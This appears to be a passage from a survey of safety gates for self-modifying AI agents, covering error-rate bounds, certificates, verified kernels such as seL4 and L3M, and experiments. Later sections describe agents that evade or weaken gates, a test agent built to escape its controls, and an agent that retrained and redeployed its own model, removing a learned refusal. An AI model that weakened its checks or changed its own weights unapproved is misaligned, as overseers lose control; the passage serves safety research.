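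The theorem concerns all programs at once, so someone may still prove that a particular program is safe. For this reason, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building systems with guarantees from the start instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards. Developers can assemble infinitely many systems that have the desired property from a finite set of base models and operations that have been proved to preserve it. A gate can also avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting whatever it cannot show to be safe. It will then reject some safe programs too, which is the subject of the impossibility theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

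The theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. A kernel can therefore always check that a proposal leaves the kernel's own files unchanged, as Ganesan's gate does, even though it cannot always determine what the changed agent will do.

Rice's theorem gives no error rates, so it doesn't distinguish an imperfect gate that misjudges one program in a billion from one that misjudges half of them. An operator choosing between the two needs a theorem about error rates.

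### Two demands on a gate

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how a gate's errors accumulate over a long series of changes. At step n, the false acceptance rate δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe. The true acceptance rate TPRₙ (for "true positive rate") is the probability that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens makes two demands:

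- **Bounded risk.** The sum of δₙ over all steps must be finite. If the gate's errors are independent and no δₙ equals 1, it then has a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change.
- **Unbounded usefulness.** The sum of TPRₙ must be infinite. Without this demand, a gate that rejected everything would count as a success.

A gate with a constant false acceptance rate of 1% fails the risk requirement, because 1% per step adds up to infinity over an unlimited number of steps. The gate has to become stricter over time, which may eventually make it reject almost every change.

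The theorem covers gates that reduce each change to a set of features, such as test scores, and accept it if the features fall in a chosen region. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any region of feature values that safe changes can reach is also one that unsafe changes can reach. Scrivens then shows that

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how much the two groups differ. The proof writes TPR as a sum over the accepted region, in which each point's probability under unsafe changes is multiplied by how much likelier that point is under safe changes. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, splits this into C, which depends on how large those ratios get, and a power of the region's total probability under unsafe changes, which is δ.

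Suppose the test scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this distance the separation, Δ, so here Δ = 1. The bound then holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72, so reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ceiling on TPR from 12.6% to 2.7%.

Under a power-law risk schedule, δₙ is at most c/n^p for some p above 1. The ceilings on TPR then add up to C · c^β times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite when pβ > 1. If the ratios in the proof don't grow too large, one can always choose a large enough β, so the gate cannot meet both demands. For example, if δₙ = 0.1/n² in the bell-curve case, the risks add up to 0.16 and the true acceptance rates add up to at most 2.1. Even if every future proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most about two in total, on average.

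The impossibility theorem covers only these power-law schedules and faster ones. The schedule δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) declines more slowly than any of them, and its sum is still finite, but the sum of δₙ^β is not. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier can in principle meet both demands under such a schedule.

### The finite case

No operator will run a gate forever, so what a gate can do over a fixed number of changes matters more in practice. Suppose it will judge N changes and the operator sets a total risk budget B, which is the sum of the δ values. In the bell-curve case, the best possible test has

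TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. Each extra bit of risk spent on one step buys less than the bit before, so it is best to divide the budget evenly and set δ = B/N.

With a budget of 1 and 100 changes, δ is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, adding the separation of 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.092. The gate accepts about 9 of 100 safe changes. The same calculation for longer runs gives:

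| Changes judged | δ per change | TPR per change | Safe changes accepted, if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00055 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000087 | 87.2 |

A test that judges 10,000 times as many changes approves less than ten times as many good ones. This ceiling also applies to the slowly declining schedules, because it depends only on the total risk.

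These figures are stricter than necessary for an agent that rarely proposes unsafe changes, because a budget of 1 limits expected unsafe acceptances to one even if *every* proposal is unsafe. If only 1 in 1,000 of a million proposals were unsafe, the operator could set δ at 0.001, still expect at most one unsafe acceptance, and accept about 18,000 safe changes instead of 87. But the operator would have to know that share in advance. If the agent began to propose unsafe changes more often, the expected number of unsafe acceptances could exceed one.

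### Why a verifier escapes the bound

Scrivens proposes replacing classification with verification. A sound verifier accepts a change only after proving it safe, so δ is zero at every step and the operator has no risk budget to divide. The gate can therefore keep a constant TPR indefinitely.

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version of a network known to be safe by a margin m. For a network that steers a robot, m is the closest the robot comes to any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. A Lipschitz constant L limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the network's weights. If a new version's weights are less than m/L from the original's, the path shifts by less than m, and the robot still avoids every obstacle in those scenarios. The verifier measures the distance between the two sets of weights and accepts the new version if it lies inside this ball of radius m/L.

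The contrast between classifying and verifying is a little misleading. In Scrivens's setup, each complete set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups overlap only after a gate reduces them to features. The ball verifier avoids this overlap because it uses all the weights and a fact about the region around one known point. A gate gets past the bound by using more information about the change, and a proof is one source of that information.

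The verifier accepts only small changes. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested it on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated L was 44.6, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposals with no false acceptances, but these proposals typically moved each weight by about 0.00033, compared with 0.01 in the classifier tests. Moving each weight by 0.01 would usually put the network at about 20 times the allowed distance, so the 500 acceptances don't show that the verifier would beat the classifiers on the same proposals. To make larger changes, the system has to measure the margin again at a new version and draw a new ball around that version, which is a form of recertification. Ten such rounds improved a simulated robot arm's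 reward by 4.31 points.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but the property it verified was much narrower than safety in the ordinary sense. The experiment changed only 147,456 added weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value of 16.3 after fine-tuning. All 50 changes sampled inside the ball passed, and the verifier's effective TPR was 0.352. This verifier would accept a model that had learned to reveal passwords on request, as long as it predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The zero false acceptance rate also depends on a Lipschitz constant that Scrivens estimated from random probes with a fivefold safety factor, whereas Scrivens proved the constants for networks of up to 17,408 weights. A later run on the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 found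 no violations in 200 fine-tuning steps, but Scrivens describes it as validating the mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety check.

### What the bound assumes

The main theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay fixed throughout the run. A self-modifying agent will also change what it proposes. If it learns which proposals pass the gate, its unsafe ones may come to look more like its safe ones, and the gate would then do worse than the table suggests. Scrivens says the finite ceiling does not need this assumption, but the formula uses the same Δ at every step, so it holds for a changing agent only if the separation never exceeds that value.

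It also assumes that each change has a true label, safe or unsafe, which a thorough enough test could reveal. This is reasonable for a robot that either hits an obstacle or doesn't, but much less so for a coding agent whose new prompt makes it run scripts more readily, because whether that is safe depends on who uses the agent and what the scripts do. Without an agreed label, nobody can measure δ.

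Scrivens limits the results to continuous changes, such as small adjustments to weights, and warns that they may not apply directly to discrete ones. Most current agents make discrete changes, editing prompts and code. The inequality would still hold for text edits whose features overlap in the required way, but someone would have to show that overlap for each kind of edit.

The assumption of fixed features matters most. In three simulated control tasks, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. At a separation of 0.09, the best gate with a budget of 1 would accept only one or two safe changes in a million, hardly better than accepting at random. All 18 classifiers Scrivens tried on the 240-weight network failed. One fixed classifier had an average δ of 0.37, and another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. An operator would want neither gate, though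 a few hundred steps are too few to show whether an infinite sum converges.

These gates used features that take little computation, however, and a test that uses more can separate the groups better. In Scrivens's synthetic data, increasing the separation from 0.5 to 2.0 raised the ceiling from 4.3 to 95 accepted changes out of 500. Two of three gates from the safe-reinforcement-learning literature reached δ = 0 once they could run the full simulation. Scrivens points out that this amounts to running the full test itself, which takes 410 milliseconds per check, compared with 0.01 for the ball verifier. That delay would be negligible for an agent that proposes one change an hour.

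Repeating a test can also help. If its errors are independent noise, averaging k runs multiplies the separation by the square root of k. With 23 runs of a test whose separation is 1, the separation becomes about 4.8, and the best gate would accept roughly half of all safe changes even at N = 1,000,000. The number of runs needed per change grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N. However, repetition removes only noise, so all 23 runs will miss a fault that the test doesn't cover.

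The theorem's limit applies to gates that put the same small effort into testing every change, however long the run gets, so I would not read it as a general case against testing.

### Certificates that stay valid at every step

A gate that collects more evidence per change needs a rule for when to stop. An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of trials in advance. If the gate keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good, the test's stated error rate no longer holds. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the gate checks and whenever it stops.

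*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) builds such a test from a betting game. The test runs the current agent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the candidate succeeds, and halves it each time only the current agent does. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the stake does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A candidate needs eight wins to be accepted if it has no losses, and ten if it has one.

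The usual alternative is to keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. ZayxShawn compared the two rules on small language models that revised their own prompts for maths and science questions. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72–100% of which did not help on fresh questions, while PACE accepted almost none. But PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average.

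*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of accepting any change that is not an improvement over the whole run. If the limit is 5%, attempt k is allowed an error probability of 0.05/[k(k+1)], which is 2.5% for the first attempt and 0.83% for the second. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, so the limit holds however many changes are tested. Failed attempts also count, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

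Later attempts need stronger evidence, but the number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error allowed for that attempt. Under a simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, giving a 5-point improvement an 80% chance of acceptance takes about 8,100 paired tasks on the first attempt, 18,200 on the hundredth and 27,800 on the ten-thousandth. The size of the improvement matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of tasks.

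If the gate cannot collect more evidence, it starts to reject good changes. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations per attempt, the test detected a modest improvement 28.7% of the time at a constant 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time at the error rate allowed for the tenth attempt. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence per attempt is capped and the error budget is finite, the expected number of acceptances is finite. This resembles Scrivens's result, though here the limit on acceptances can be too large to matter in practice.

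Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, guarantee a minimum total gain instead. Their gate requires a candidate to do better on tasks the current agent fails and to change little on tasks it already handles. It then subtracts possible losses and measurement errors from the gain, and accepts the candidate only if the remainder is positive. With high probability, the total improvement over a run is at least the sum of these remainders. If the mix of user tasks drifts, the guarantee shrinks by the accumulated drift.

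This rule stops working for agents that are already good. Suppose tasks are scored pass or fail, the rule allows a 5% change on tasks the agent already handles, and measurement error totals 3 points. Once the agent succeeds on about 92% of tasks, the remaining possible improvement is too small to cover the allowance and the error, so the gate can approve nothing more. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that measures a candidate's actual losses and can approve changes beyond that point, but they prove that the amount of testing needed must rise as the remaining gains shrink. In their experiment on data-science coding problems, the gate adopted only 2 of 288 generated outputs, although later repeated runs indicated that between 26% and 39% of the outputs met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them.

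All these guarantees also depend on where the test data come from. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines an anytime-valid gate with a fixed error budget, but leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent's own changes alter the data the gate receives. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of the live coding runs because it took too long.

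More importantly for safety, these certificates apply to an average score. A change can raise the average while making a rare disaster more likely, and Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses. An operator could include permission violations in the score, but a violation that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would barely affect the score on a test of 8,100 tasks.

### Limiting what the agent can become

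A gate can also reuse one test set without spending an error budget if it restricts what the agent may become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when an agent that changes its own way of learning can still learn reliably. It measures the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. A family with high capacity can fit almost any past data, so a good fit gives little assurance about new data.

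The theorem concerns the standard guarantee that, given enough examples, the learner will probably find a model close to the best in its family, whatever distribution the examples come from. The guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent can reach, taken together. Limiting each family separately isn't enough. A family containing a single model has zero capacity, but an agent that could move among infinitely many such families might be able to fit anything.

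In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever doing so improves its utility. With no cap on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of labels, including random ones, even though each step may look like an improvement. They see the same pattern in a coding agent that keeps adding tools, memories and planning steps until it passes a visible test suite.

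They propose a gate with two conditions:

- The new model's error on a validation set must be lower than the current model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that either measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the required real improvement.
- The new family of models must lie inside a larger family, fixed before anyone sees the validation data, whose capacity is at most K(m). The cap K may depend on m, the number of training examples.

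If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the measured error has to fall by 0.08. Even if both measurements are off by 0.03 in the unhelpful direction, the true error still falls by 0.02. Because ε bounds the measurement error for every model in the capped family at once, the gate can use the same validation set for any number of proposals. The margin also limits how many changes the gate can accept, because each one must lower the true error by at least 0.02. If the agent's error starts at 0.30 and the best model in the capped family has an error of 0.10, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

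The rule requires a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, ε is √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples, so a capacity K of 1,000 and an ε of 0.03 require about a million examples. The capacity of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so the rule is hard to apply usefully to a large language model. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, a condition that an agent would violate by changing its own tasks. Learning may still succeed without the guarantee because, as Sengupta points out, breaking a theorem's assumptions does not make its conclusion false.

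In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), the same researchers apply the idea to human correction. They argue that if an agent's capacity grows far beyond the corrective feedback it receives, it can fit each correction as a special case and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. It would pass a test on the corrected cases while becoming harder to correct in general. They therefore propose testing, after each self-modification, how much a fixed batch of corrections still changes the agent. This is a position paper with a small synthetic study, so whether deployed agents lose correctability this way remains open.

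The two-gate rule works only while the agent cannot weaken it. Wang and colleagues note that an agent seeking higher utility may have a reason to relax the capacity cap, and require an immutable gate, outside enforcement or another gate that protects the first. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot rewrite. They assume that this layer works correctly. A certificate issued under the old rules does not authorise a change to the layer.

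## Machine-checked proofs about kernels

The tests and certificates described so far work only if the protected layer that runs them works correctly. Anderson wanted the equivalent layer of an operating system to be small enough for people to analyse completely. With machine-checking, a computer does part of that analysis. People state a property precisely, and a program confirms that it holds in every case covered, including cases no tester thought of.

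If there are few cases, a computer can try them all. For example, if a gate's decision depends on a status with three possible values and on two yes-or-no facts, a computer can check all 12 combinations instantly. An operating system has far too many possible states for this, so people (or, lately, AI systems) write a general proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Either method may cover the production code itself or only a model, a simplified description of the code. A result about a model applies to the real system only as far as the two match.

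### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always follow a precise specification. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For example, it lets the scheduler, which chooses what runs next, pick anything that is ready to run. The executable specification also defines how each operation works, so its scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first entry that is ready. The C code carries out the same search with pointers and arrays. They proved that the executable specification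 allows every behavior of the C code, and that the abstract specification allows every behavior of the executable one. Many properties proved of the abstract specification therefore hold for the C code too.

For self-modifying agents, the most useful part of the proof is how it treats programs running on the kernel. It assumes that such a program may change anything it has access to, in any way, at any step, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The proof assumes nothing about how capable the program is, so a more capable program gains no advantage as long as the proof's other assumptions hold.

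Early use of the seL4 kernel exposed 16 defects in its C code before work on the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates. Since 2009, the seL4 project has found no case in which the verified code departs from its specification, though it has found small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. This is the project's own count, but it covers more than 15 years of testing and deployment.

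seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the result depends. The main ones are:

- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel correctly and put it in a valid starting state.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved.
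- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The project knows that this is false, since the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

Developers originally had to trust the compiler as well. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code.

The guarantee also depends on the permissions the operator sets, because seL4 prevents one component from modifying another's data only if it lacks permission to do so. If a company gave its coding agent write access to the tests that grade it, seL4 would correctly let the agent change them. seL4 could therefore protect an immutable kernel from the agent, but someone would still have to write and verify the code that approves or rejects proposed changes.

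Each proof also applies only to particular configurations. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, did not finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In June 2026, the company ARYA Labs described a kernel built specifically for AI systems that might act against their own controls. It is a separate program that decides whether the AI system may carry out each consequential action, including changes to itself. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* sets four requirements for such a control:

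- **Separate process.** The control runs apart from the agent, which cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
- **The only path to action.** Every consequential action has to pass the check before it takes effect, because the deployment provides no other route.
- **Fail-closed.** Without a verifiable reply from the control, the action does not happen. If the control isn't available at startup, the agent doesn't start either.
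- **Externally signed evidence.** Each allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control does not hold.

Of the four properties, separation and the single path correspond to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, while failing closed and signed evidence go beyond them. Anderson also requires the monitor to be small, which is not one of the four. In case the kernel itself is compromised, the log lets an outsider work out what the policy required and compare that with what the kernel allowed, though only after the action has happened.

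ARYA Labs supplied two proofs, both about failing closed. One used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to check a model of the gate. Z3 searched for a state in which a gate configured to fail closed opened even though the kernel had not allowed the action or the connection had failed. The search proved that the model has no such state. Z3 also confirmed that the model includes gates configured to fail open, to which this guarantee doesn't apply. An operator therefore has to make sure that the real gate is configured to fail closed.

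The other proof covers production code. A tool called Kani checked every possible input to one function in the circuit breaker, a component that blocks requests when the kernel has been failing. The function has the 12 cases from the earlier example: the breaker is closed (normal operation), open (blocking requests) or half-open (trying one request to see whether the kernel has recovered), a waiting period is or isn't over, and a trial request is or isn't under way. Kani confirmed that a request can proceed only if the breaker is closed, if it is half-open with no trial under way, or if it is open and the waiting period is over.

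None of these inputs describes the agent's proposed action, so the Kani proof cannot show that the kernel refuses a dangerous self-modification. The proof also assumes that other code correctly reports the waiting period and the trial request. ARYA Labs tested the code that evaluates policy, signs approvals and maintains the log, but did not prove it correct.

The kernel's history is one reason to care about the unproved code. ARYA Labs first wrote the kernel in Python and then translated it into Rust. The two versions produced matching output on 1,000 prepared requests, apart from fields expected to differ. After deployment, the first full daily comparison found nine differences, including some in decisions, that the earlier sampled checks had missed.

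### The tests by the kernel's maker

ARYA Labs also tested the kernel on a replica of a self-improving system that it runs in production. It built an agent whose objective was to escape its controls and had it attempt 1,000 self-modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core, which includes the policy, the limits on autonomy and the kernel itself. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless changes to other modules. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones, as intended.

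Zero successes in 704 attempts rules out a success rate above about 0.42% with 95% confidence. This assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the chance of 704 failures in a row is (1 − p)^704, which is about 5% at that rate. A kernel that let through one such attempt in 1,000 would still have passed the test about half the time.

All 704 attempts came from one purpose-built program with a fixed list of targets, so they may not have been independent. If a single rule refused them all, they provide little more evidence than a handful would. The bound does not apply to methods that the program did not try. In lower-fidelity tests, the kernel also handled 6,240 adversarial authorization requests without a bypass, but the same limitation applies to those.

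These tests cover the decision about whether to allow a self-modification, which the proofs omit. ARYA Labs recorded only that decision and did not confirm that the allowed changes took effect. It assumed without testing that the agent could not read the operator's signing key or change the policy service's settings. It also ran the tests itself and had not yet commissioned outside specialists to attack a live deployment. The results are a good reason to commission such an attack, but don't replace it.

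### Rechecking invariants at every release

A proof about one version of a kernel may not hold for the next. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes rechecking a fixed set of invariants, or properties that must always hold, at every release. Under this method, developers also write the acceptance tests for each new feature before the feature itself. Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open agent runtime.

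The main invariant is that no action takes place without a capability token, a single-use permission that the runtime's control component issues for that action. Soni built a small model of this mechanism with 291 reachable states. A checker visited every state and found no action without a valid token. It also confirmed that a token works only once and that an agent does nothing in the steps after a supervisor pauses it.

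A checker with a bug might approve everything, so Soni also runs it on three models that are broken on purpose. One allows an action without a token, another lets a paused agent continue, and the third accepts a token twice. The checker found all three violations and gave the shortest route to each, which took 4, 8 and 5 steps. The release fails if the checker misses any of them. Catching three known faults does not show that the checker would catch a different one, but any operator could benefit from testing an ordinary test suite the same way.

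Over six further releases, Antahkarana's test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original invariants held unchanged. This is limited evidence about the new code, because if a release leaves the model unchanged, an exhaustive check of that model can only repeat its earlier result. Evidence about the new code has to come from comparing it with the model. Soni does this by replaying records of the runtime's execution through the model and failing the release if the model rejects one. The model accepted all one million records in the reported check, but the records were synthetic.

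Antahkarana can also propose changes to its own policy. A fixed procedure classifies each change as making the policy stricter or looser. The runtime may adopt a stricter policy on its own if it passes the tests, but a person must approve a looser one. In one demonstration, the runtime lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. A later release also let the runtime improve its abilities, but only through a gate that requires a verified gain and that the runtime cannot edit. In a trial with a small language model, this gate accepted a change that raised accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected another that only made the model more confident.

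The checked models leave out the learned component that scores how risky an action is. If it gives a harmful action a low score, the control component may issue a token, and the main invariant will still hold. Soni also acknowledges that the results are self-graded and that rechecking past releases does not prove that future ones will preserve the invariants.

### L3M and the tools an agent writes for itself

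In October 2026, Amazon researchers released L3M, a harness written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about checks in the code that actually runs, so the proofs and the program are less likely to diverge. A change to the harness that breaks a proved property will not build.

L3M gives an agent a token for each kind of access it has, such as access to certain folders or websites. Any operation that interacts with the outside world requires the matching token. The agent can extend itself by writing new tools as small Lean programs, each of which must declare the kinds of access it uses. L3M offers the agent a new tool only if the agent already holds the necessary tokens, so adding tools doesn't expand its permissions. For example, an agent without network access could add a tool that counts the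 unfinished tasks in its files, but not one that downloads a web page.

Other theorems establish that an agent cannot grant itself permissions and that a sub-agent never starts with more permissions than its parent has. Eisenach and colleagues also show that a descendant's permissions can extend beyond those recorded for the first agent, because a child legitimately receives access to its parent's own branches of the code, which the parent's record does not list. They therefore prove a limit on descendants' permissions that allows for this access.

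The proofs cover individual checks rather than a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues rely on informal argument and tests to show that the checks together confine a malicious program. They also trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and a small amount of other code.

The restrictions reduce how many tasks a model can solve. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. It solved 27.0% of them using only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, and 41.7% when L3M also let it run shell commands without review. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, it solved 59.5% with permission checks turned off. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between the two harnesses to L3M's lack of tuning. But the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% happened within L3M, so it is a better estimate of the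 restrictions' effect.

### The gap between a proved property and safety

The four systems differ greatly in how much a computer has checked:

| System | What the computer checked | Important parts outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | All the kernel's C code after startup, against a full specification | Hardware, boot code, the operator's choice of permissions |
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | A model of the gate and one production function with 12 cases | Policy evaluation, signing, the log |
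| Antahkarana | Mostly small models of 8 to 291 states | Learned risk scores, the full match between model and code |
| L3M | Individual checks in the running code | How the checks combine, the compiler, the operating system |

A kernel with even the most thorough of these proofs can still enforce a bad policy. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". The Unfireable Safety Kernel does not yet have a formal policy for deciding which self-modifications to allow. In the earlier example of a company's coding agent, a bug-free gate would still activate an unsafe version that passed the company's tests.

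A sensible policy can still permit harmful acts. An agent with permission to edit a file can edit it badly. If an operator gives one L3M agent access to both private source code and an unrestricted network, the agent can leak the code without breaking a rule. L3M limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow, so its guarantee is most useful when those permissions are narrow.

The proofs also do not cover hardware or keys. A faulty chip can change a value in memory that was assumed constant in the proof. Anyone with the operator's key to the Unfireable Safety Kernel can sign a malicious policy, and the kernel will enforce it. The log lets outsiders detect the misuse but does not prevent it. ARYA Labs plans to require approval from several people, which would reduce the danger from any one of them.

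A proof also stops applying when someone changes the code it covers, so changes to the kernel need their own recertification. seL4's developers found that the size of a change was a poor guide to the work of updating the proof. They designed and added a small system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke properties on which much of the proof depended. A rule that treats every short edit as minor would have wrongly classed that change as minor.

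AI is greatly reducing the human labor such work requires. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used Google's AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. At this scale, re-proving a small kernel after every repair starts to look practical.

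Somebody still has to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, which is more than Exo's entire core. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal figures support their argument.

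A self-improving agent could also make its proofs easier by weakening the theorems they have to prove. L3M will not build if a change breaks a theorem, but it will build if the change weakens the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the optimizing agent to hold the specification and evaluation criteria and to check which assumptions each proof uses. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly accept a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against an approved specification. An agent can safely write proofs about its own kernel under such an arrangement if the kernel protects the theorem statements and the list of permitted assumptions along with the code.

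## Experiments on agents that change themselves

Proofs can establish what a self-modifying agent might do and what a gate would stop, but only experiments can show whether real agents change themselves without being asked, and whether they become less safe when they do. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most use coding agents, which already have the tools to edit their own code.

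### Whether agents change themselves unasked

An early test, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), gave agents a strong reason to edit themselves. Agents worked on ordinary tasks, such as a long series of arithmetic problems, on a computer that also held the agent's own configuration file. In one task, a setting in the file limited the agent to fewer messages than it needed to finish. In another, a setting made each reply too slow. The agent had to find the file and change the setting before it could do well. Easier versions hinted that it needed to do this. In the hardest version, an edit that broke rules described elsewhere on the computer shut the agent down.

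Each model made ten attempts at each task. The most capable models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored far higher than the others, and scores fell as the hints became vaguer. No model passed the hardest versions. These scores measure ability more than inclination, because the tasks rewarded the edit and Fronsdal and Lindner chose system prompts that brought out the behaviour.

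Two years later, the security company Irregular tested whether agents are inclined to modify themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) concerns models whose weights anyone can download, so a company can run a model on its own machines and retrain it. One instance of such a model powered a coding agent, and another instance of the same model powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated requests in ordinary language into a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got none of the held-out test queries right.

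Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent traced the problem to the model that answered users, retrained it and deployed the new version. Because the same model also powered the agent, future instances of the agent would run on the retrained version.

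How often agents chose this repair depended on the model and its environment. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The retraining also had effects nobody had requested. Irregular showed that an updated model could learn sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's changes removed a refusal the model had learned. Both effects reached every service and agent running on the shared model, so a repair to one application could change which requests an unrelated one refused.

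The agent did not have to bypass any controls to do this, because Irregular had given it the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, and the instructions did not rule out using them. The experiment therefore shows what can happen without a gate, but it is not evidence that agents evade gates. The invented language may also have made retraining look more attractive than it would for most bugs, because the model had to learn the language.

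Irregular's recommendation closely matches the two constraints. Training a model and deploying one may each be a legitimate part of an engineer's work, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately approved. Irregular therefore recommends controls on whether an agent may change the model at all, and on how the changed model is tested and approved.

Removing an agent's training tools would not be enough to stop it from changing itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model worked out why it was failing and edited the responsible weights directly, without training. In a test the researchers had specified in advance, one edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems, or about 32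 more correct answers.

In another test, the model repaired a damaged copy of itself. It located the corrupted block of weights and filled in values of its own without reading the originals. It used only written maths problems to find the repair, but the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7% to 70%, or 83% of the undamaged model's. A weight edit can evidently have large effects on tasks very different from those used to design it. The effects here were helpful, but harmful effects could likewise appear on tasks very different from those a gate tests.

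The ability depended on model size. The smallest of four models in the same family, with 2 billion parameters, made no edit. The larger model needed only hours on one graphics processor. If a kernel forbids an agent from starting training jobs but lets it write to the weight files, the agent could still change its own weights.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

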